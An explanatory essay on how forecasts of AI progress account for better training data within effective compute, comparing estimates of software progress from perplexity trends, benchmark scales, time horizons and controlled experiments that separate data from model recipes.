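# Steady or bounded: how forecasts of AI progress should count gains from better training data

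## What is effective compute, and where does better data enter it?

Forecasters use effective compute to track and project progress in artificial intelligence. It is the amount of computation used to train an AI model, multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses that computation compared with a reference year. Developers gain efficiency by improving their algorithms, such as the design of the network, and their training data. Many forecasts of when AI systems will reach some level of ability extrapolate past growth in effective compute, so they depend on how both computation and efficiency will change.

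Suppose better data has halved the computation needed for a given level of performance every year for five years, making training 32 times as efficient. If the halving continues, better data will multiply efficiency by another 32 over the next five years. If developers have already found most of the good data, the gain might be a factor of 4, with nearly all of it coming early. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how two forecasts that agree about chips, budgets and algorithms can differ by a factor of eight in effective compute.

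### From training compute to effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. For language models, researchers commonly estimate it by multiplying six by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the network) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. This count does not measure how much the model gained from each operation.

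To capture that, researchers plot capability against training compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explains in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that better algorithms or data shift this curve to the left, because the same capability now needs less compute. Suppose a developer has an old training recipe and a new one, where the recipe includes the data:

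| Benchmark score | Old recipe (FLOP) | New recipe (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 0.25 × 10²⁴ |
| 60 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 70 | 16 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ |

The new recipe reaches every score with a quarter of the compute the old one requires, so its compute efficiency gain is 4. A developer who still uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP now reaches a score of 70 instead of 60. The old recipe would have required 16 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 70. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute efficiency gain, so the developer's effective compute is now 16 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

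Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, sketches how an AI company would probably do the calculation, again with made-up figures. The company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and a better 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. It then uses the 2025 curve to estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match the new model, say 10²⁶ FLOP. Effective compute has therefore grown tenfold in a year. The larger training run accounts for a factor of 3, and better methods account for the remaining factor of about 3.3 (10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵). The calculation doesn't distinguish new algorithms from new data.

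The curves in the table are parallel, but real curves may not be. Ho cites experiments comparing the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Researchers call such a gain scale-dependent, and any single figure for it holds only at one size of training run.

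### Orders of magnitude and the three-part sum

Forecasters usually express these multipliers in orders of magnitude, or OOM. A multiplier's size in OOM is its base-10 logarithm, so a factor of ten is 1 OOM, a doubling is 0.30 and a quadrupling is 0.60. This lets forecasters add gains instead of multiplying them. A gain of 4 followed by a gain of 25 makes a gain of 100, which in OOM is 0.60 + 1.40 = 2. Growth rates convert the same way. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* finds that a given capability needs about six times less training compute each year, which is 0.78 OOM a year.

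Splitting the efficiency gain into a part from data and a part from everything else gives a sum with three terms:

log E = log C + log A + log D

Here E is effective compute, C is training compute, A is the efficiency gained from software other than data, and D is the data multiplier. Suppose C grows fourfold a year, A grows 1.5-fold and D doubles. E then grows by 0.60 + 0.18 + 0.30 = 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of twelve. If D stopped growing, E would grow by 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of six.

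Adding the terms like this assumes that better data is worth the same factor whatever the algorithm. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) partially tested this assumption in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small language models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Adding one number for each recipe to one for each text collection explained 88% of the variation in scores. Few of the improvements in recipes seem to have depended on a particular text collection, or the reverse.

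Their compute multipliers combine less neatly. Measured separately, data improved efficiency 1.51-fold a year and model recipes 1.24-fold, which multiply to 1.87. Measured together, from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair, the gain was 1.57-fold a year. That gap is wider than the error bars, although Patel and Han suspect that the error bars on the model recipes are too narrow, and their training runs stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP, far below commercial scale. A forecaster can always make the two parts multiply to the total by measuring one first and assigning the remainder to the other. But the split then depends on the order, so D is useful for accounting but has no single true value. On these figures, data is worth 1.51 a year if it is measured first and about 1.27 if it is measured second.

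### What counts as better data

Language models go through two main stages of training, and the word "data" means something different in each.

In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict each next token in a very large body of text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this as training a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor. Better data at this stage mostly means better selection from existing text. Patel and Han began with OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection they used, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole internet, and its makers trained a separate classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

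In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader, usually automatic, scores the attempts, and the developer updates the model to make successful strategies more likely. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), this stage teaches models skills such as solving science problems, writing code and behaving as helpful assistants. Pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text after the first stage of training, does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a forecaster who measures progress by that loss will miss any gain from better reinforcement learning data.

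Data at this second stage consists of tasks, graders and the simulated environments the model acts in. *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (Barber and Denain, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 people in the industry, describes two examples. In one, the model must fix a bug in a software project, and the grader runs the project's tests. In the other, the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a replica of the Airbnb website. The interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. A task's difficulty has to suit the model, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. One suggestion was to discard a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning data therefore becomes less useful as models improve, unlike a good encyclopedia article.

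Across both stages, Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes data quantity, quality and coverage:

- **Quantity** is more data of a kind the developer already has, such as more articles like those in Wikipedia.
- **Quality** is data that teaches the same skills to a higher standard, such as step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems prepared by experts.
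- **Coverage** is data on knowledge and skills that were missing before. An example is a recording of an expert building a financial model in Excel, where the earlier data held only finished models.

The quantity of data mostly counts toward C. Training compute already depends on the number of tokens, so a developer who trains the same model on twice as much similar text doubles C and leaves D unchanged. The exception is when text is scarce and the developer must repeat it. Patel and Han note that dozens of passes over a small, heavily filtered collection work less well than fewer passes over a larger, rougher one, so a larger supply of text can also raise efficiency.

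Quality fits the definition of D best, since better data lets the model reach the same skill with less compute. Coverage fits less well, because if the old data holds no trace of a skill, no amount of compute spent on it will match the new model, and the efficiency gain has no finite value. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, gives a similar example. Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge argues that matching it with Llama 2's data, even in unlimited supply, would take many orders of magnitude more compute. He adds that Llama 2 probably still does better on obscure forum posts from 2008, so the measured size of a coverage gain depends on what the benchmark tests.

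Some apparent gains from better data also reflect compute used elsewhere. Developers often use a large model to produce training material for a smaller one, then count only the smaller model's compute. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Counting only DistilBERT's compute suggests a gain of more than thirtyfold, but training both models took 3% more compute than training BERT alone.

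### Why the label "algorithmic progress" hides data

Many researchers call all growth in compute efficiency "algorithmic progress". The name suited earlier work on image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. The networks they compared were trained on the same standard set of images, which left little room for better data to contribute. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) studied the same benchmark and included a separate term for data, but that term represented the data's scale rather than its quality.

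Language model developers choose their own training text and change it from one model to the next, but researchers still applied the existing method of measurement to these models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues measured how much less compute was needed over time to reach a fixed level of performance, and they mentioned textbook-quality examples and dataset pruning among improvements in data quality. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page likewise groups algorithms, data quality and training techniques under gains "often called algorithmic progress". Millidge objects that the term means whatever is left over after compute, and argues for separate terms for compute, algorithms and data. Ho, who has used the term, now considers it something of a misnomer and prefers "software progress".

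The problem carries over to forecasting models. Neither Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* nor *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) has a separate setting for data. The first projects spending and hardware prices to get "physical FLOP", then adjusts the result for algorithmic progress to get "effective FLOP". The second applies a single "algorithmic multiplier" to training compute, and the multiplier's growth depends on how much compute developers use for experiments.

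Combining data and algorithms into one trend would be harmless if they improved for the same reasons, but they may not. Developers can apply an algorithm to new models without using it up. Most of the text collections that Patel and Han compared, however, are selections from a single archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and Patel and Han describe better selection as drawing down a finite stock. The combined trend doesn't show how much of the progress depends on that stock. Millidge proposed testing this directly by holding compute fixed and training models with 2022 and 2025 recipes on data from each year. Patel and Han's grid of recipes and text collections is close to that experiment, at a small scale.

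### The steady and the bounded assumption

A forecaster who gives data its own term has to specify how that term grows. Under the steady assumption, the data multiplier rises by the same factor every year without limit. The reasoning is that any one source of improvement may run out, but developers will keep finding others, as they did when they moved from filtering web pages to paying experts and building practice environments. Forecasters who extend a single overall efficiency trend at a constant rate also make this assumption, even if they never considered data.

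Under the bounded assumption, the multiplier keeps rising but by a smaller factor each year, and it approaches a fixed total. One reason to expect this is what Davidson calls the human-quality ceiling, the best data that developers can readily get from human experts and existing human work. Filtering and expert demonstrations bring training data up towards that level, but going beyond it is harder because developers must construct better data than any that exists. Davidson expects a slowdown at that point but explicitly rejects the idea of a wall, so the argument supports slower growth more strongly than it supports a fixed limit.

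In the earlier example, compute adds 0.60 OOM a year to effective compute, other software adds 0.18 and data adds 0.30. Under the steady assumption, effective compute keeps growing at 1.08 OOM a year for as long as compute and other software keep contributing at those rates. Growth can start at the same rate under the bounded assumption, but it then gradually slows towards 0.78 OOM a year.

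## How do the standard estimates count better data?

Researchers mostly estimate software progress by subtraction. They work out how much of the improvement in AI models can be explained by extra training compute and attribute the rest to software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the method to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists cannot trace to more capital or labour. The remainder includes gains from better data, but the standard estimates do not separate them out.

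### Fitting a time trend to perplexity

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Ho and colleagues collected results for about 400 language models on three standard texts: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text. Each result is a perplexity, the exponential of the model's average error per token. A perplexity of 20 means roughly that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. For 231 of the models, published between 2012 and 2023, they also knew the date, the number of parameters and the size of the training text.

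They began with a scaling law from 2022, which predicts a model's error (its loss) from its size and its training text:

loss = u + a / N^α + b / T^β

N is the number of parameters and T is the number of training tokens. The term u is error that no model can remove, and a, b, α and β are constants. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third shrinks as T grows. Ho and colleagues left u out of their preferred version because they could not estimate it precisely from their data, and including it hardly changed the result.

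To allow for progress, they replaced N and T with "effective" amounts that grow with the calendar:

N_eff = N × exp(p × y)  and  T_eff = T × exp(q × y)

Here y is the number of years since a reference date, and p and q are constant growth rates. Two models with the same number of parameters and the same amount of text now have different predicted losses if one came out later. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × T, compute efficiency grows at the rate p + q. The published coefficients imply a p of about 0.06 and a q of about 0.90. Their sum is 0.96, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of 2.6 a year, or halves every 8.7 months.

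The headline figure is a halving time of 8.4 months, the median over many resamplings of the data, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, or 0.43 OOM, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3 times. Forecasters usually round the yearly gain to 3 times. The ten best-fitting versions of the model together gave a similar median halving time, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

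The trend implies that software progress from 2014 to 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, or 4.3 OOM. Training compute grew about a millionfold, or 6 OOM, so software accounted for roughly two-fifths of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues got the 22,000 figure by compounding the yearly rate, and they caution that they never directly observed a gain that large.

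They also divided the credit using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that adds the possible causes one at a time, in every order, and averages how much each one contributes. Between a simple recurrent network from 2012 and GPT-3, more parameters accounted for 49% of the improvement, more text for 32%, better use of parameters for 2% and better use of text for 17%. Over all the pairs of models they compared, scale accounted for 60–95% and software for 5–40%.

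Those percentages are shares of the fall in perplexity, so a forecaster cannot apply them to orders of magnitude of effective compute. Neither text share corresponds to the data multiplier, because "more text" is quantity, which already counts towards training compute, and "better use of text" combines gains from better text and better algorithms.

### Where better data enters the trend

T counts tokens regardless of their content. If a developer trains on the same number of better-chosen tokens, the lower loss can be attributed in the formula only to the model's later date, so the gain is counted in q.

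In an experiment that Ho and colleagues cite in an appendix, other researchers trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on a fixed amount of text. Its perplexity on WikiText fell from 8.27 to 5.59 when the text included Wikipedia and other high-quality sources. Average software progress lowers perplexity by around 10% a year, so this one change in the data was equivalent to three to four years of progress. Ho and colleagues expect the change to have affected only a few models in their collection, including GPT-2.

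The value of q includes both gains from better data and gains from algorithms that learn more from the same text, so its high value does not prove that nearly all the progress came from data. Ho and colleagues list their inability to separate the two among the study's limitations. The division between p and q is also unstable. Neither differs reliably from zero on its own, and when one comes out higher the other comes out lower, so only their sum is well determined. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from text to parameters.

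Ho and colleagues built exponential growth into their formula before fitting it to the data. They tested for a single change of pace by comparing the rate before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Only the 2017 cutoff showed a pronounced difference, with faster progress afterwards, but they had too little data to rule out smaller changes. Some of their alternative formulas let α and β drift over time instead, and these fitted about as well, but none had efficiency levelling off towards a limit. The 8-month figure is therefore an average from a model that assumes steady growth. It is good evidence of how fast efficiency grew but weak evidence that the growth was steady. Ho and colleagues also say that progress could slow if researchers have already found the easiest improvements, or speed up with more investment.

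### From perplexity to benchmark scores

Few people want a model for its ability to predict Wikipedia. Benchmarks are closer to what users care about, but models soon reach the top of each one, which makes long comparisons difficult. Epoch AI's *Rosetta Stone* paper, from December 2025, deals with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and the expected score is

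score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests. On this scale the GPT-4 of March 2023 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year.

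The next step relates capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family differ in size but share their algorithms and data, so k measures what compute alone contributes. It averaged 0.168. The term b captures everything else, and it rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and the exponential of 1.77 is about 6, so compute would have had to grow about sixfold each year to produce the same improvement.

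Data is constant within each family, so its entire effect is in b, not k. The researchers then fitted a straight line to b over time, which again assumes that efficiency grows exponentially.

The figure of 6 is also uncertain because k is estimated from just twelve models. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a yearly gain of 4 times, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20 times. With confidence intervals included, the families' estimates range from 1 to 50 times a year. Epoch AI's researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs so much. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, suggests that it may be because Meta trained every size of the model on the same text. The larger versions had more parameters but no more tokens, so the extra compute may have achieved less than if both had grown together. That would lower k and make software progress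 look faster.

Applying other methods to the same scores also changes the estimate. Estimating k from all models at once gives about 3 times a year, and an ordinary regression gives 20 times a year.

### Time horizons, catch-up and a best guess

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a 1% increase in training compute was associated with an increase of about 0.45% in the horizon. At that rate, the observed growth in horizons required effective compute to grow roughly 14-fold a year. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 a year for software (95% interval 2 to 37). Unlike the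 perplexity estimate, this one includes some of the gains from post-training.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives much higher figures. For each of a series of capability levels on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median decline across levels was 16 times a year for 2023–2025. An average using weights Scher chose was 57 times a year, which the title rounds up to 60.

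Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2 times a year to about 30,000. In the most extreme case, xAI's Grok 3 used a great deal of compute, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. No discoveries made in that week could explain the difference. A commenter argued that such a spread shows the method is unreliable. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and one large Llama model, the weighted average fell to 44 times a year, while the median stayed at 16. Scher's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

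This is a rate of catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Scher distinguishes it from software's contribution to reaching new capabilities, which is what forecasts of the most capable models need.

After reviewing these estimates, Ho put software progress at about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, counting all stages of training. Ho says this is a judgement that could change from day to day. The review also widened the 95% interval on the original perplexity estimate to between 1.5 and 64 times a year, after an update to the data.

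| Estimate | Measure of capability | Gain per year | Range | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Perplexity, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) | 0.43 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Time horizon | 3.5× | 2–37× (95%) | 0.55 |
| Epoch AI, *Rosetta Stone* | Combined benchmark scores | 6× | 1–50× (across families) | 0.78 |
| Ho, best guess | Judgement from several estimates | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | 1.00 |
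| Scher, overall view | Benchmark index, catch-up only | 20× | 2–200× (80%) | 1.30 |

Prices offer a rough check on these estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The factor for software is about 3 a year, after counting only open models to limit the effect of competition and removing the fall in hardware prices. But this is the cost of running a model, which developers can lower by spending more on training, so it supports "several times a year" but not any particular row of the table.

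### Perplexity and benchmarks register different data gains

Data helps most on tests that resemble it. Adding Wikipedia to the training text was bound to improve results on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles. A large set of worked mathematics problems would barely improve a model's predictions of encyclopedia entries but could greatly raise its mathematics scores. Perplexity on a fixed text therefore reflects the benefit of data that improves predictions of that text and misses much of the benefit of other data. The 2024 study also leaves out reinforcement learning data.

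Benchmark scores capture more of these gains, but can exaggerate them. Scher notes that the index used for the catch-up estimate is weighted towards tasks that require a model to operate software tools, and that almost nobody trained models for such tasks two years earlier. An older model then scores low because it lacked the relevant training data, and the method counts this as a very large reduction in the compute needed. Reasoning models distort the estimate further because they also use more compute when they answer, which the training figures leave out.

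Developers may also choose data to suit particular benchmarks. Epoch AI's researchers tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which at least one leading laboratory had published a score with those on which none had. Models came out 0.12 higher on the publicised set, or less than three months of frontier progress. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The test cannot detect data that improves all the popular kinds of task, such as coding and mathematics, at the expense of work that no benchmark covers.

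Estimates of software progress are 2.7 times a year on perplexity and 6 times a year on benchmarks. This difference is poor evidence that progress sped up, because the estimates cover different years and stages of training and count different kinds of better data.

### Distillation leaves out the teacher's compute

DistilBERT's apparent reduction in compute is typical of distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". The reduction is included in the data multiplier because the usual accounts count only the student's compute.

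Suppose an older model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a new student model distilled from a teacher model matches it with 10²⁴. The apparent gain is tenfold, but if the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP, the student and teacher together used about ten times as much compute as the older model. Which figure is right depends on the question. For a company that can already use the teacher, the tenfold saving is real, and Scher keeps distilled models in the catch-up estimate because later developers will normally have earlier models to learn from. For forecasts of the most capable models, Ho points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't let a developer reach higher ones with 10²⁵ FLOP.

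Both Ho papers excluded models known to be distilled. This is hard to do for recent models because laboratories seldom disclose how they made their training data. Epoch AI's researchers suspect that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5, and that many models of the past year or so trained on unknown amounts of synthetic text. Putting the known distilled models back changed their estimate only from 6 times a year to about 5. This small change offers limited reassurance, since both figures would include any undisclosed cases.

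Distillation also makes the data multiplier depend on training compute. Data improved in the past partly because developers kept enlarging their training runs, which produced bigger teacher models. If those runs stopped growing, teachers would probably improve more slowly too, and an extrapolated efficiency trend does not account for that slowdown.

### The trend assumes equal software at every laboratory

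The perplexity model assumes that efficiency depends only on the date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this rules out, for example, Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in the same year. Random differences between laboratories would not bias the estimate, but laboratories decide how much text to use after seeing how well their methods work, which can bias it in either direction.

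If the laboratories with the best software also use the most text, the fitted formula attributes some of the software's effect to the text, and the estimate of progress is too low. The estimate is too high if laboratories with better software use less text because they need less. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when the correlation between software quality and quantity of text was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5.

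Data filtering is one plausible source of a negative correlation, although Whitfill does not discuss it. A developer who discards most of a web collection has fewer tokens of higher quality. If this is common, the model would overstate the yearly gain.

There is some evidence that the standard estimates greatly overstate progress. In experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, the exponent β, which measures how much additional text helps, is about 0.37, whereas the historical data gave 0.04. Because the estimated rate of progress is divided by β, Whitfill's first-pass calculation is that the rate could be nine times too high. Correcting for this would reduce a gain of 2.7 times a year to about 12% a year. Whitfill adds that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and attributed it to the range of model sizes in their collection,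 but Ho has since called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

The *Rosetta Stone* method is less exposed to this problem because it estimates the effect of compute from models that share a recipe and lets b differ between models. However, it depends on twelve Llama models. As a remedy, Whitfill prefers experiments in which researchers set the compute or the algorithm themselves.

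All these estimates also either assume that a software improvement gives the same multiplicative gain at every scale or lack the data to test whether it does. Experiments have since traced most of the measured gains in algorithms, however, to two changes whose benefits depend on scale.

### What a forecaster inherits

The sixfold rate, 0.78 OOM a year, is the combined growth of log A and log D in the notation used earlier. A forecaster who extends it at a constant pace assumes either that data keeps its share of the growth indefinitely, or that other software improvements speed up by exactly as much as data improvements slow down. Nobody argues that the two would offset each other so exactly, so in practice the forecast assumes steady gains from better data.

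That term can be large. If, for illustration, better data supplied half of the 0.78 OOM a year (a sixfold gain), ten more years of the trend would include 3.9 OOM from data, an improvement of about 8,000 times. At Ho's best guess of 10 times a year, the same share would come to 5 OOM, or 100,000 times, which is about 1.1 OOM more than at the sixfold rate.

Recent papers build on these estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts the 8.4-month halving time into a continuous growth rate of 0.99 a year and pools it with a price-based estimate for its baseline. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the sixfold figure, then multiplies growth in hardware, investment and algorithmic efficiency to get a more cautious estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. Both treat the software component as algorithmic efficiency. In the forecast by Whitfill, Snodin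 and Becker, software progress can slow if growth in compute for experiments slows, but not because good data runs short.

A forecaster who does consider data can make the opposite mistake and count its gains twice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute, algorithms and data as three separate drivers of progress, and gives algorithmic efficiency a growth rate of 2 to 6 times a year. That range matches the interval from the perplexity study, which already includes gains from better data, so adding an allowance for data quality would count them again.

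## How much of the measured progress came from better data?

Researchers need experiments that change either data or algorithms while holding the other fixed to separate their contributions to the standard estimates. Patel and Han ran the most direct experiment of this kind and credited most of the gain to data. Another study attributes most of the 22,000-fold gain estimated by Ho and colleagues to two changes in algorithms, which leaves little for data. The two studies start from different models and measure performance differently, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

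### Seven recipes and seven text collections

Patel and Han used seven model recipes, from GPT-2's in 2019 to OLMo-2's in 2025, and seven text collections, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. The recipes differ in the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the network's parameters), how the network represents word order, and several other components. The training budgets ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP in five steps. At each budget, Patel and Han varied model size, and therefore the amount of text, and kept the combination that best predicted unseen text from the same collection.

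Loss on any one collection of text is not a fair way to compare models trained on different text, so Patel and Han compared scores on OLMES, a set of ten benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, compute efficiency rose 12.0 times from changes in data between 2019 and 2025, and 3.7 times from changes in model recipes. A model trained on the 2025 text needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the score of one trained on the 2019 text with 10¹⁹ FLOP. Patel and Han summarise the result as 3.24 times more efficiency from data than from models, which is the ratio of the two multipliers. In orders of magnitude, the gains are 1.08 and 0.57, so data accounts for about two-thirds of their sum.

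Progress was uneven from year to year. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and they expect very different data to help on tests of coding or problem-solving. One newer model recipe, NeoX, scored below GPT-2 at the largest budget even though it predicted held-out text better. The lower score may be due to noise in the benchmark. Patel and Han had to extrapolate to get the multipliers for NeoX and the Pile.

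The small scale of these training runs probably increases data's share of the measured progress. Small models have little spare capacity, so low-quality text harms them more. Many improvements to model recipes matter mainly because they make large training runs possible, by keeping training stable or keeping thousands of chips working together efficiently. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP hardly needs them. Patel and Han therefore warn against concluding that model research mattered much less than data.

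Other choices in the experiment make it understate the contribution of better data. Most of the collections are selections from the same web archive, and the experiment doesn't measure what developers gained by paying experts, generating synthetic text or building reinforcement learning environments. It also leaves out any progress in tokenizers, the components that divide text into tokens, because all the models used the same one.

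### Data's share depends on the order of measurement

The separate gains multiply to about 44 (12.0 × 3.7). The gain measured jointly, 1.57 times a year, compounds to only about 15 over six years. Patel and Han do not calculate data's share of this joint gain, but their figures imply the following shares, measured in orders of magnitude:

| Method of dividing the joint gain of 15 | Data | Model recipe | Data's share |
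|---|---|---|---|
| Credit data first | 12× | 1.25× | 92% |
| Credit data last | 4.1× | 3.7× | 52% |
| Average the two orders | 7.0× | 2.1× | 72% |

The average in the third row is the Shapley value for two causes, which is a convention for sharing credit rather than a better measurement. Even 52% is uncertain. It falls to 36% at the ends of Patel and Han's one-standard-deviation error bars that are least favourable to data (1.29 times a year for recipes, 1.49 jointly).

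One possible reason for the gap between 44 and 15 is that the improvements overlap. For instance, cleaner text and a better optimizer might both reduce the harm that noisy examples do to a small model, so a developer who already has one would gain less from the other.

The combined compute gain can be smaller than the product of the separate gains even though, as found earlier, simple addition explains 88% of the variation in scores. Adding scores is equivalent to multiplying compute gains only if scores rise with compute at the same rate for every combination of data and recipe. Suppose better data adds 3 points, a better recipe adds 1.5, and every tenfold increase in compute also adds 3. The separate gains are then worth 10 times and 3.2 times the compute, or 32 times together. If the combined version instead gains 4 points for every tenfold increase, its advantage is still 4.5 points,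 but that is worth only 13 times the compute.

Measurement error may also account for some of the gap. Patel and Han trained each of the 49 combinations in the grid only once, at a single budget, although they used at least three runs for each point on the scaling curves. Scores were also sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, and Patel and Han could not tune it exhaustively for every recipe.

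### Two algorithms whose gains grow with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the algorithms behind the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component to measure how much efficiency the model loses. Their baseline was a modern Transformer with just 3.6 million parameters.

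Most components mattered little. A newer activation function, which transforms the signals inside the network, improved efficiency 1.17-fold, and a newer way of encoding word order improved it 1.44-fold. Moving normalization, a step that rescales the signals, earlier in each layer improved efficiency 1.87-fold, while changing the type of normalization improved it only 1.09-fold. A modern optimizer improved efficiency 1.67-fold. Different learning rate schedules changed it by less than 5%.

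The gains were smaller still in combination. Multiplying the separate estimates for four components gives 3.55, but a Transformer with all four old components was only 1.33 times less efficient than the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in the Model T. Including the change from the older LSTM design to the Transformer raises the product to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Patel and Han's shortfall, 15 instead of 44, is similar in proportion.

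No gain of that size comes close to 22,000, so the researchers tested whether the gains grow with compute. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and fitted each family with a curve:

loss − u = k × C^(−α)

As before, u is error that no model can remove, and C is training compute. k sets the height of the curve, and α sets how quickly additional compute reduces the loss. The fitted α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4, even if nobody improves the algorithm. A Transformer with the older components had an α of 0.089, so later refinements hardly changed α.

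The other large gain came from dividing compute differently between parameters and text. Under a rule published by Kaplan and others in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. The "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found that both should grow by about 3.2 times. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this change from published formulas instead of training models, and found that it is small around 10²⁰ FLOP and approaches tenfold at the scale of leading models. The change calls for more text, but it should be counted as an algorithmic gain and left out of the data multiplier because it is a better way of spending compute.

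In the paper's first version, the two changes together account for 91% of the measured progress between 2017 and 2025, counted in orders of magnitude. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that much of this depends on larger training runs. The total gain over those years is 21,400-fold along the path leading developers followed, but only 155-fold if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

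### What the unexplained remainder implies about data

The first version, from November 2025, explained a 6,930-fold gain out of the 22,000-fold total, leaving a factor of 3.18 unexplained. A revision in November 2026 lowered the explained gain to 3,360-fold, which raised the unexplained factor to about 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues had suggested that the unexplained part could come from data selection, better tokenizers or many smaller innovations.

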